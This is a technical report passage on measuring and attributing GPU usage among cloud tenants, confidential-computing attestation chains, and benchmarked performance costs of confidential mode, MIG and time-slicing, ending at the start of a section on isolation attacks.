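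### What the usage figures measure

The most familiar figure, "GPU utilisation", is the percentage of time in which at least one kernel was running. According to the *nvmlUtilization_t* entry in NVIDIA's programming reference, each reading covers between a sixth of a second and one second. The "memory utilisation" reported next to it is the percentage of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory, not how full the memory is.

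SM activity is more informative. It is the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads assigned to it, averaged over all SMs. A kernel that keeps a fifth of the SMs busy throughout scores 20%. But an SM counts as active even when its threads are waiting for data, so NVIDIA calls a value of 80% or more necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the GPU.

Tensor activity, the fraction of clock cycles in which a GPU's tensor cores were busy, comes closest to measuring AI work. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small matrices. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models.

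The three figures can differ greatly for the same program. Gu and colleagues ran a kernel with a single thread that only counted upwards in a loop. On an H100, which has 132 SMs, such a kernel would show 100% GPU utilisation for as long as it ran, but SM activity would be 1/132, or about 0.8%, and tensor activity would be zero. More realistically, a program might fill every SM with threads and then leave them waiting for memory. GPU utilisation and SM activity would both be close to 100%, while the tensor cores did very little.

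A provider that can read tensor activity could use it in the FLOP formula instead of an assumed utilisation, but some error would remain. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a test program on an A100 reaches about 93% tensor activity and 253 trillion operations per second. That is 81% of the A100's advertised 16-bit peak of 312 trillion, so multiplying the peak by 93% would overstate the work by about 15%. One likely reason is that the counter measures a share of clock cycles, while the advertised peak assumes the chip's top clock speed. A chip that slows down to limit heat or power does less arithmetic per second at the same tensor activity. The provider must also know the number format.

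Power draw, in watts, covers the whole GPU. It rises with both arithmetic and data movement, so it measures computation less directly than tensor activity does, but the provider can check it with a meter outside the chip.

DCGM reports the activity figures once a second by default and at most ten times a second. Each figure is an average over the interval. Some GPUs can't record every figure at once, so DCGM switches between them and estimates the values it misses. Since the Hopper generation, NVIDIA's management library has offered a steadier source of these figures. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that the library calculates averages from counters that run continuously, so it doesn't miss short bursts of work. However, it doesn't release the raw counts, so a verifier who wants a total has to rebuild it from the averages.

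### Dividing usage between tenants

MIG makes this fairly easy, because DCGM reports activity for each instance as well as for the whole GPU. A tenant's share of the GPU is

share = (SMs in the instance ÷ SMs available in MIG mode) × activity of the instance.

In NVIDIA's worked example, two 3g.20gb instances on an A100 are each about 98.6% active. Each tenant therefore uses 42/98 × 0.986, or about 42%, of the available capacity, and together they use 84.5%. Most of the rest is the compute slice assigned to neither instance. The same calculation cannot give each tenant's power use, because the meter gives only one reading for the whole GPU.

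When virtual GPUs take turns on a chip, the records needed to cap estimates of a tenant's usage depend on the scheduler, which decides whose turn it is. Under the "fixed share" rule, each virtual GPU gets a constant portion of the time, and unused turns stay idle. With four equal virtual GPUs, no tenant can exceed a quarter of the chip, so billing records alone set a useful ceiling. "Equal share" divides the time by the number of virtual GPUs running, so the provider also needs a record of when each one started and stopped. The default, "best effort", passes unused turns to whoever has work waiting. A tenant paying for a quarter of a GPU could use nearly all of it while its neighbours were idle, and only measured usage would reveal this.

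The provider also has to know whether a usage percentage was measured by the hypervisor or inside the virtual machine. If a tenant with a fixed quarter of the GPU uses all of it, the hypervisor reports 25%, because it measures usage against the physical chip. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software Management SDK User Guide* (2026) defines the guest's figure relative to the most that the virtual GPU may use, so the same usage reads as 100% inside the virtual machine. Confusing the two would give a fourfold error. Both figures measure time on the engine, so two tenants with equal percentages may have done very different amounts of arithmetic.

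GPU usage is hardest to attribute to individual containers. Clusters usually collect GPU readings through a program called DCGM-Exporter, which cannot match readings to containers when Kubernetes shares the GPU through MPS, according to NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service in Kubernetes*. Time-slicing can cause a similar problem. A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *DCGM-Exporter* reports identical figures for every container on a time-sliced GPU, although DCGM does not support that chip. If each container shows the usage of the whole GPU, adding the figures counts the same work several times.

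## Technical documentation: confidential computing and attestation

A hypervisor manages the memory of the virtual machines it runs, so it can normally read that memory too. A tenant with a valuable model or sensitive records may want more protection than the provider's promise not to look. Confidential computing protects data in use by running the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Attestation lets the tenant check this protection remotely before uploading anything secret.

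### How a confidential GPU job starts

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP run a job inside a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates the memory and connects devices, but it can access the data only in encrypted form.

As the virtual machine boots, the processor measures its software by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each component. On TDX, one register holds the hash of the machine's initial contents, usually its firmware, and four more record later stages. Another value identifies the TDX module, Intel's software for isolating virtual machines. The virtual machine can add 64 bytes of its choice to the attestation report. These normally include a random number from the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

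Outsiders cannot check this first report, because it is valid only on the machine that made it. The virtual machine sends it to the quoting enclave, a small protected program that runs elsewhere on the server. The provider installs this program, but Intel has signed it. The enclave signs the report with a key derived from a secret unique to the processor, and Intel's certificates authenticate that key. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security company CENSUS of TDX machines with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, traces this chain up to Intel's root certificate. On an AMD server, the verifier relies on AMD's certificates instead.

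A verifier cannot learn what the measured software does from a valid signature alone. CENSUS rebuilt the quoting enclave from Intel's source code and got the same hash, so outsiders can confirm what that program contains. It could not do the same for the TDX module, because Intel offered no comparable method at the time. A Google tool reproduced the hash of the virtual machine's firmware, but part of the firmware's source remained opaque. The tenant therefore still has to trust the provider for one component.

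NVIDIA gives each H100 GPU a unique key and certifies it, and a trusted component on the chip measures the firmware. The GPU then signs a report covering the firmware stored on the card, the firmware that the driver loads, and the permanent settings burned into the chip's fuses.

Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU's attestation report to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a signed result. The virtual machine can also make the comparison itself. Either way, the verifier depends on NVIDIA for the chip, the key, the firmware and the reference values. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a setup that runs the attestation check before any container starts.

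The GPU's report does not cover the driver that sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with that setup. Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU's report, which provides it only if the virtual machine also checks the integrity of its own disk.

The verifier must also check that the two reports come from the same machine. Intel's service for combining them did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tried it, so CENSUS linked them itself. Its virtual machine created a certificate, put the certificate's hash in the 64-byte field of the processor's report, and used the same certificate to secure the connection over which it sent the GPU's result.

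The last step is the exchange of session keys, which encrypt traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the GPU releases these keys only after the attestation chain validates. In CENSUS's tests, the virtual machine also had to switch the GPU into a "ready" state after every reboot before the GPU would accept work. The client uploaded its workload once all these checks had passed.

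This chain doesn't need the provider's signature. The tenant trusts Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA, instead of the provider's staff. But those staff still have physical access to the server, and researchers have used such access to break TEEs.

### What an attestation report proves

A valid pair of reports shows that a genuine GPU was running known firmware, attached to a virtual machine that started with known software. This helps with the register of chips that compute accounting requires. Each GPU has its own key, so an operator could not easily list one chip twice or list one that doesn't exist. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* covers similar inventory details, including the server model, the processor's TEE mode, the number of GPUs and their firmware.

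Attestation reports don't show how long a job ran, how many operations it performed or what it was for. Suppose two tenants launch identical copies of a virtual machine with standard training software. One fine-tunes a small model for an hour, while the other runs its GPU at full speed for a month as part of a frontier training run. Both virtual machines have the same software hashes because the tenants load the model and data after launch.

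Even the evidence about software mostly describes its state at launch. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that a program's presence in the measured software does not guarantee that it runs. Settings outside the measurement also cause problems. The paper cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which stressed incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities.

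### What a usage record would need

To support a usage record, the GPU would need a running count of its operations that the tenant's software could not change and that survived resets. It would have to sign that count together with its identity and a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier could then measure usage without relying on the tenant's report, by requesting a reading at the start and end of a billing period and subtracting the first from the second. If the count on an H100 rose by 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, the chip averaged about 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

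The measurements CENSUS describes do not include such a count. The GPU driver keeps counters that only increase, but they track encryption key updates.

Software could provide part of the record without new hardware. A monitor inside the virtual machine could log the work and put the log's hash in the 64-byte field, so that the quoting enclave signs it along with the launch measurements. A verifier would then know which software produced the log, but its figures would be only as reliable as their source. A monitor that serves a known model can estimate the work from token counts. For a tenant's own training code, the monitor would need the GPU's activity counters, which confidential mode switches off.

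How much a verifier can learn about a tenant's purpose from the hash of the measured software depends on how narrow that software is. The verifier can infer a lot if the virtual machine can only serve one particular model, but very little if it is a general-purpose training environment.

### What confidential mode hides

NVIDIA's H100 GPU has three confidential computing modes. With confidential computing off, the GPU works as usual. With it on, the GPU blocks outside access and disables all performance counters, because an attacker could use them as a side channel. A third mode, for developers, turns the counters back on but disables the security protections, so a tenant cannot have both.

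The provider's host system switches between the modes, but the attestation report shows when developer mode is on, so a provider could not secretly use that mode to watch a tenant who checks the report.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at a confidential-computing company, encountered the restrictions on NVIDIA's newer B200. NVIDIA's profiling tool ran but did not trace the GPU's kernels, and the usual timers for GPU operations became unreliable and could return negative durations. Both restrictions are deliberate, since detailed traces and precise timings could reveal protected data. To time their work, they instead read a clock register on the GPU and measured total throughput.

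The provider loses less than this list suggests, because when it attaches a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the tenant's driver controls the counters even without confidential mode. Confidential mode mainly removes the provider's ability to read the virtual machine's memory. It also prevents an honest tenant that ran at 20% utilisation from supporting that claim with tensor activity figures, even if the tenant is willing to disclose them.

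NVIDIA specifies what confidential mode disables. What remains follows from where each measurement is taken:

| Reading | Who can read it on an ordinary whole GPU in a virtual machine | Who can read it in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Provider | Provider |
| Server power and main-board sensors | Provider | Provider |
| Amount and timing of network traffic | Provider | Provider |
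| Contents of the virtual machine's memory | Tenant and provider | Tenant; the provider sees only encrypted data and patterns of access |
| SM activity and tensor activity | Tenant | Nobody, if "all performance counters" includes these |
| Traces of individual kernels | Tenant | Nobody |
| The GPU's overall utilisation and power | Tenant | Apparently still the tenant |

The last row is based on tests by Asad and Grunseid, who report utilisation and power readings for GPUs in confidential mode. They also found that a GPU left in an unclear state by earlier programs showed 100% utilisation and drew more power while doing less work. Rebooting fixed the problem. A provider that estimated work from those two readings would have credited the tenant with too much work.

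Power measured outside the server should remain about as informative when confidential mode is on. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not increase energy use, and sometimes reduced it because the GPU spent more time waiting for data. The provider can still use power readings to estimate an upper bound on a tenant's compute and look for the broad patterns of training. It would struggle to narrow that estimate much without the tenant's cooperation.

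### Running the monitor inside the TEE

A TEE can also make monitoring more acceptable to the tenant. The two sides agree on a monitor and run it inside the TEE, where it can examine the tenant's code and data. Attestation shows outsiders which monitor is running, and only the monitor's verdict leaves the TEE. The workload certificates that Baker and colleagues propose for AI chips use the same principle.

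Gloria Z argues for this approach in an essay, writing that people too readily assume they must give up privacy to prevent the misuse of AI. The essay was written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.

Gloria Z's main example is a hosted model. Every request passes through software that applies safety filters and records how much compute it used. The software adds a summary to a tamper-evident log at regular intervals. Flagged requests go to a second private system for a decision. An auditor reviews the software's source code and checks that its hash matches the one in the attestation report, without reading anyone's conversations.

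Some of the technology needed to verify AI computation already exists. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the smaller company Tinfoil have published designs for private AI services in which the user's device checks an attestation before sending data. An auditor could make much the same check. Gloria Z therefore expects commercial demand to fund some of the work that governments would otherwise have to require. Attestation also slows computation far less than current cryptographic proofs do.

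Attestation suits hosted models better than rented machines. A company serving a model can keep its software unchanged and publish it for review. A tenant training a model changes its code often and normally has administrator rights, which it could use to shut down monitoring software. The monitor would therefore have to run where the tenant's code can't reach it, and recognising disguised training would still be an unsolved problem.

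Gloria Z also describes difficulties in using TEEs to verify an international agreement. The hardest is that anyone who can certify a hardware key can, in principle, produce valid reports for software that never ran, without having the chip. CENSUS found the same concentration of power at Intel, the only company that can use the private key that certifies a processor's attestation keys. A government is unlikely to accept evidence that a company in a rival country could forge.

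The hardware is also difficult to inspect. Auditors can read published source code and rebuild the software, but they cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches its design, and manufacturers keep most designs secret. Gloria Z sees some promise in open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, though the manufacturing process remains opaque.

Both objections matter less in an ordinary cloud contract. A provider and a tenant in the same country usually trust NVIDIA already, and the tenant has no obvious way to make NVIDIA forge a report.

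Even if the hardware is sound, an operator could run one virtual machine with the monitor and a second without it. TEEs isolate the two, so the monitor would not detect the second. On current NVIDIA systems that give each confidential virtual machine a whole GPU, the second machine would have to use a different GPU or wait until the first machine's GPU is free. The verifier would then have to account for every GPU at all times, which is the same problem that compute accounting faces without TEEs.

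Small gaps add up. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in which 1% of the capacity goes unaccounted for. That is the equivalent of 100 GPUs:

100 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

At that speed, an operator running the chips at their peak could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold in the institute's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. At 40% utilisation it would take about 290 days, still short enough for a determined operator. Gloria Z suggests combining attestation with power readings, surprise checks and re-running samples of the declared work, but considers the problem of completeness unsolved.

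### What the products support in late 2026

Confidential GPU computing began with one GPU per virtual machine. The *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* for NVIDIA's 580-series software list new support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. NVIDIA's version for containers was more limited in early 2026, when the early-access release supported only AMD processors and one GPU per virtual machine, according to *Platform Support*.

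Confidential jobs can now use several GPUs in one server. In April 2025, CENSUS found that NVIDIA had designed the H100's encrypted channels to support transfers between GPUs but had not yet enabled them. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running both inference and training on eight B200s with encrypted links between the chips. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. NVIDIA has also extended the protected area to a whole rack with its NVL72 system, which puts 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 processors in one security domain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, so a confidential run of that size would need protected connections between many racks.

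Support for confidential computing on fractions of a GPU is less certain. In theory, each MIG instance on an H100 would have its own driver and encryption keys, which would let tenants who distrust each other share the chip. But when CENSUS tried to enable MIG on a confidential machine in April 2025, the GPU returned a "Not Supported" error. CENSUS could not tell whether the cause was Google's configuration, the hardware or NVIDIA's software. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has since released the driver that Gu and colleagues found missing.

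Google is bringing confidential computing to its AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). In November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx, which uses the same silicon as its TPU 8t training chip but replaces Google's host processor with one from AMD. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as a system for confidential inference and small-scale training and lists it as "Coming soon".

AMD says the system verifies a TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Data stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU. While the TPU processes the data, AMD promises only "hardware isolation", which is a weaker description than encryption.

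Tom's Hardware notes that Google has not published a full specification, the memory capacity, the number of chips per cluster, a price, a release date or any customers' names. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that, according to Google's documentation, customers cannot yet attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

The most important missing detail is how attestation will work. With an NVIDIA GPU on Google Cloud, NVIDIA vouches for the chip and Google runs the data centre. Google both designs the TPU and rents it out. If Google also certifies the TPU, tenants will have to trust their cloud provider for half of the evidence, because AMD's signature will cover only the host processor. TechRadar reports that some customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres, where Google would at least be separate from the operator.

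## Benchmarks: what isolation costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, timed a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 and got 99.8% of the normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving commands and data between chips in encrypted form, so it depends on how often a tenant's software does that. Throughput losses for whole workloads on confidential GPUs range from almost nothing to more than half. In the worst case Yin and Wang report, a model ran at about 41% of its normal speed.

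### A paired test on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on one server, with the same GPUs and disks. One run used a confidential virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode, and the other used an ordinary virtual machine with the GPUs in normal mode. Both runs used a virtual machine, so the difference excludes any slowdown from virtualisation itself. They rebooted the server between runs to clear leftover GPU state, which had made an early test show a performance loss of 16% instead of about 2%.

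Their main inference test used a model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active per token. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.5% on four GPUs and by about 3% on eight. A smaller model lost 34–39% on a single GPU with unmodified serving software. Training on eight GPUs took about 10–13% longer, excluding their worst training result, a 24% increase for a model trained in an 8-bit number format. They advise against using that format in confidential mode.

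The inference figures for four and eight GPUs are medians of five runs. Most of the other figures come from single runs, which Asad and Grunseid say can vary by about two percentage points.

Most measurements on Blackwell-generation chips come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Like Asad and Grunseid, Yin and Wang work for a confidential-computing company. Tinfoil (2026), which runs AI models in TEEs, looked for earlier public benchmarks of confidential computing on Blackwell and found none. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* puts performance at 98% of normal, which matches the results from well-tuned setups but not those from unmodified software.

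### The cost of each command

The server's processor starts each GPU kernel by sending a command called a launch. Asad and Grunseid found that a launch takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command passes through an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds don't depend on how long the kernel runs, so software that runs many short kernels slows down the most.

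Text generation is that kind of work. A model generates text in decode steps, each of which produces the next token for every request in the batch. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program imitating a model with 36 layers. Each layer needs five matrix multiplications and the output needs one more, which makes 181 launches per step.

| How the program sends the 181 launches | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
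|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| Recorded in one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

The graph in the second row is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that the processor can start with a single command.

Asad and Grunseid estimate the added time by multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds, which gives 181 × 12 = 2,172 microseconds here. The measured difference between the two modes is 3,714. Some of the remaining time is probably due to lost overlap between the processor and the GPU. In normal mode, the processor can send the next command while the GPU is still working on the last one, so sending 181 launches separately lengthened the step by only 144 microseconds, although the launches should take 624. If confidential mode prevented all such overlap, the step would take 2,589 + 181 × 15.7, or about 5,430 microseconds,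 which still leaves more than 900 unexplained. The time per launch may also vary, since Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs in one confidential group and describe 12 as a minimum.

The estimate worked better for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM splits its graph at every layer that performs attention (the calculation that relates tokens to one another), leaving about 185 launches per step. With eight requests in the batch, a step took 4.51 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode. The difference of 2.28 milliseconds is almost exactly 185 times the delay that confidential mode adds to each launch.

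Yin and Wang instead traced nearly all the lost time on their B300 to small copies from CPU memory to the GPU, for which vLLM kept allocating new memory. Each copy took 32 microseconds in normal mode and 1,389 in confidential mode, and 1,138 such copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. They ruled out kernel launches because sending kernels separately slowed both modes equally. The two teams used different chips and different versions of vLLM, which may be why they disagree.

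Both explanations imply a fixed delay per step, which matters less as steps get longer. A delay of 2.28 milliseconds reduces throughput by a third when a step takes 4.51 milliseconds, but by only 13% when it takes 15 milliseconds. Larger batches and larger models both make steps longer.

### Copies that keep the GPU waiting

After each decode step, the GPU copies the new tokens back to the processor. Serving software normally avoids a delay by starting the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the processor has to wait for the copy to finish, and the GPU waits too. With 64 simultaneous requests, Asad and Grunseid saw throughput for an 8-billion-parameter model fall from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The GPU's utilisation reading dropped from 74% to 57%.

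Moving the copying to a separate thread fixed most of this, because the main program could carry on in the meantime. In a single-GPU test, the time per output token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode. The headline loss of less than 1% for patched software comes from a 72-billion-parameter model, where a fixed delay would matter less anyway, so it isn't a before-and-after comparison with the 34–39% loss.

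The choice of baseline matters as much in Yin and Wang's results. They tested a 27-billion-parameter model on one B300:

| Setting | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (the default) | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 |
| Overlap off | 4,153 | 4,104 |

With overlap on, which is the default, confidential mode reduces throughput by 21%. Yin and Wang put the loss at about 1% when overlap is off in both modes. A tenant in normal mode would leave overlap on, however, and compared with the best result in normal mode, the loss is 9%. The team ran each configuration only once because it had limited time with the B300s.

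Copying a whole model to the GPU is slow too. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they designed for confidential mode. Loading time matters little to a tenant who runs one model for weeks, but it adds up for one who keeps switching models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested model switching on an H100 and found throughput 45–70% higher without confidential mode, which means that confidential mode reduced throughput by 31–41%.

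Attestation itself adds little delay. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured about 1.2 seconds to attest a virtual machine and its H200 GPU, with the verifier on the same server.

### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs share the work and exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. The B200 encrypts this traffic. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption slowed direct transfers by 11–18%. They put the loss at about 10% for operations in which all the GPUs combine their results. For the most common of these operations, however, they report 185 gigabytes per second normally and 156 in confidential mode, a loss of 16%.

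This overhead grows with the amount of data, so larger batches do not reduce its share of the running time as they do for launch overhead. Its effect depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend exchanging data.

Training involves a lot of such exchange. For a 41-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, confidential mode lengthened each step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and the rate of useful arithmetic fell from 627 to 550 trillion operations per second. A provider that estimated this tenant's FLOP using a utilisation figure from training runs without confidential mode would overstate the total by 14%.

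During inference, the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt and much less while generating each token, so isolation slows short answers the most. With 1,024-token prompts, the speed loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The 1.1% is probably too low, because another single run with the longer answers gave 4.8%. The five-run medians of 2.8% and 3.6% are more reliable.

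The speed loss also depends on how software divides a model among the GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid split the attention calculation between two GPUs, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With another model, where each GPU handled attention for its own requests, the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found far larger slowdowns in training. With encryption, training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the worst slowdown to about three times. NVIDIA had not released the drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. They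 checked these programs against a real confidential H100, but only with a single GPU, so the check did not cover data exchanged between GPUs. The results show how much encryption in software can slow training, but they are weak evidence about chips that encrypt NVLink traffic themselves.

All these training tests ran on a single server. Frontier training connects thousands of servers, and confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory that such clusters normally use. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. The slowdown for a frontier training run could therefore be much larger than 13%.

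### Why the H100 and H200 results differ

Published results for one GPU seem to disagree widely, partly because researchers calculate their percentages differently. If confidential mode reduces throughput from 120 tokens per second to 100, the tenant has lost 17%, but one could also say that the ordinary machine is 20% faster. The figures below all use the first method:

loss = (normal throughput − confidential throughput) ÷ normal throughput.

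Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on H100s rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Isolation reduced throughput by 4.4–7.5%, with the smallest losses for large batches and long prompts.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. At a fixed rate of requests, they report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the gap by the throughput in confidential mode. By the formula above, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. A second test, which held the number of simultaneous requests constant, gives losses of about 10–17%.

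Wang and colleagues also report that requests took about 20–30% longer in confidential mode. Requests seem to have spent most of their time in a queue, because the test sent the smaller model 10 requests per second, and their second test suggests it could complete only about 1.5 per second. On the ordinary machine, requests waited an average of 280 seconds for the first token and took another 35 seconds to finish. In confidential mode, they waited 341 seconds and took another 40. After the first token, confidential mode was therefore about 15% slower, which is closer to the loss in throughput.

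Schambach and colleagues report the largest overheads, 35–63% of throughput for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200. They probably also divided the lost throughput by the confidential figure, because the time between tokens rose by at least 35%, which at a fixed batch size means about 26% fewer tokens per second. If so, the true losses are about 26–39%. The model used 8-bit numbers, batches ranged from 1 to 64 requests, and prompts and answers were only 128 tokens long. A fixed delay takes up a larger share of short steps like these, and the loss did shrink as the batches grew.

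Isolation slows faster chips by a larger percentage. With the same workload and software, Yin and Wang measured a speed loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, because the B300 finished its calculations sooner while the delays from isolation stayed about the same.

Comparisons are most reliable within a single study, where the same team changed only the protection. Across studies, the closest match is between Chrapek and colleagues' results and Wang and colleagues' results for the smaller model, since both tested a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100. Even so, Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4–8%, while Wang and colleagues measured 11–16%, about twice as much. The cause is unclear because Chrapek and colleagues used a server with an AMD processor, Wang and colleagues used one with an Intel processor, and the latter did not measure where the time went.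 The B200 result of 34–39% fits the H200 result fairly well, since both come from 8-billion-parameter models on one GPU with unmodified software. The 1–3% figure comes from a much larger model running on several GPUs with tuned software, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the others.

### The cost of dividing a GPU

MIG slows a tenant's work very little. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) reports that inference throughput rose in proportion to the instance's share of the chip. An instance covering the whole GPU was slightly slower than the same GPU with MIG off.

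The larger cost is capacity that the provider can't sell. *Flex-MIG* (2025) describes how tenants whose needs fall between two sizes must take the larger one. For example, a tenant that needs five compute slices and 25 gigabytes on a 40-gigabyte A100 must take the next size up, the whole GPU, which leaves two of the seven compute slices and 15 gigabytes of memory unused.

Gaps also form as tenants come and go, because an instance of a given size can start only at certain positions on the chip. A GPU may have four adjacent free slices and still be unable to hold a four-slice instance, as *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) illustrates. The provider can rearrange the slices only while the affected instances are idle. *OrigaMIG* (2026) notes that unused slices are expensive because GPUs account for most of a server's cost.

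Schedulers can reduce the waste by choosing positions carefully. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) proposes a fragmentation score that counts the placements a GPU can no longer accept and gives more weight to those with more memory. In its example, one partly filled GPU scores 8 and a more fragmented one scores 16.

When tenants take turns on a GPU, no slices are stranded, but tenants can delay one another. *Berth* (2026) measured this on a data-centre GPU, where frequent interruptions by a second program reduced a background job's throughput by only 1.2%. The harm could be much greater for a tenant who needs quick answers. A request to ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, took 5.3 milliseconds, and the GPU was busy for only 68% of that time. In each gap between kernels, a neighbour with work waiting could take the GPU for a full turn.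 If each turn lasted 2 milliseconds, three of them would roughly double the time for the request.

Those gaps are also the reason to share the GPU, which would otherwise sit idle for 32% of each request, or about 1.7 milliseconds. That is the most time a neighbour could gain without slowing the first tenant. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) explains that time-slicing never runs two tenants' kernels at once, so it can't use the SMs that a running kernel leaves idle. MPS can, but *Hummingbird* (2026) notes that programs sharing a GPU this way often slow one another.

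Sharing can make a tenant's work faster. In *Berth*, the same matrix multiplication took 8.5 milliseconds on a busy GPU and 13.3 milliseconds on one that had lowered its clock speed while idle. A provider that measured work by the time the GPU was busy would record 56% more computation for the second run.

### Measured costs by mechanism and workload

The confidential-mode rows give throughput losses, calculated with the formula above where a study reports something else.

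| Mechanism | Workload | Chip | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode | Inference, 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software, long answers | 4–8 B200s | 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Confidential mode | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 8 B200s | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Confidential mode | Inference, 8-billion-parameter model, unmodified software | 1 B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
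| Confidential mode | Inference, 27-billion-parameter model, default settings | 1 B300 | 13–26%, depending on the test | Yin and Wang |
| Confidential mode | Inference, 7-billion-parameter model | 1 H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Confidential mode | Inference, 7- and 30-billion-parameter models | 1 H100 | 10–18% | Wang and colleagues |
| Confidential mode | Inference, 8-billion-parameter model, short prompts and answers | 1 H200 | About 26–39% | Schambach and colleagues |
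| Confidential mode | Inference with frequent changes of model | 1 H100 | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Confidential mode | Training, 16-bit | 8 B200s | About 10–12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Confidential mode | Training, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 20% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MIG | Job needing five compute slices and 25 GB | 1 A100 | Two of seven compute slices unused | Calculated from the available sizes |
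| Time-slicing | Background job interrupted by short kernels | 1 data-centre GPU | 1.2% of throughput | *Berth* |
| Time-slicing | Image recognition beside a busy neighbour | 1 data-centre GPU | Up to one full turn lost in each gap between kernels | *Berth* |

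## Attack experiments: how well the isolation holds

Researchers have passed information between MIG instances, between virtual GPUs and between GPUs joined by NVLink. On some workstation cards, a program without special rights has taken control of the whole server. An intruder with that control can rewrite the provider's usage records, whereas spying on a tenant leaves them correct.

The leaks take two forms. In a side channel, the attacker uses timing, power or a shared component to learn something about a victim who isn't cooperating. In a covert channel, a program on the victim's side is written to send data across the boundary, so the attacker must first get that program running there. A working covert channel therefore doesn't prove that anyone could spy on an unsuspecting tenant.

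### Leaks between MIG instances

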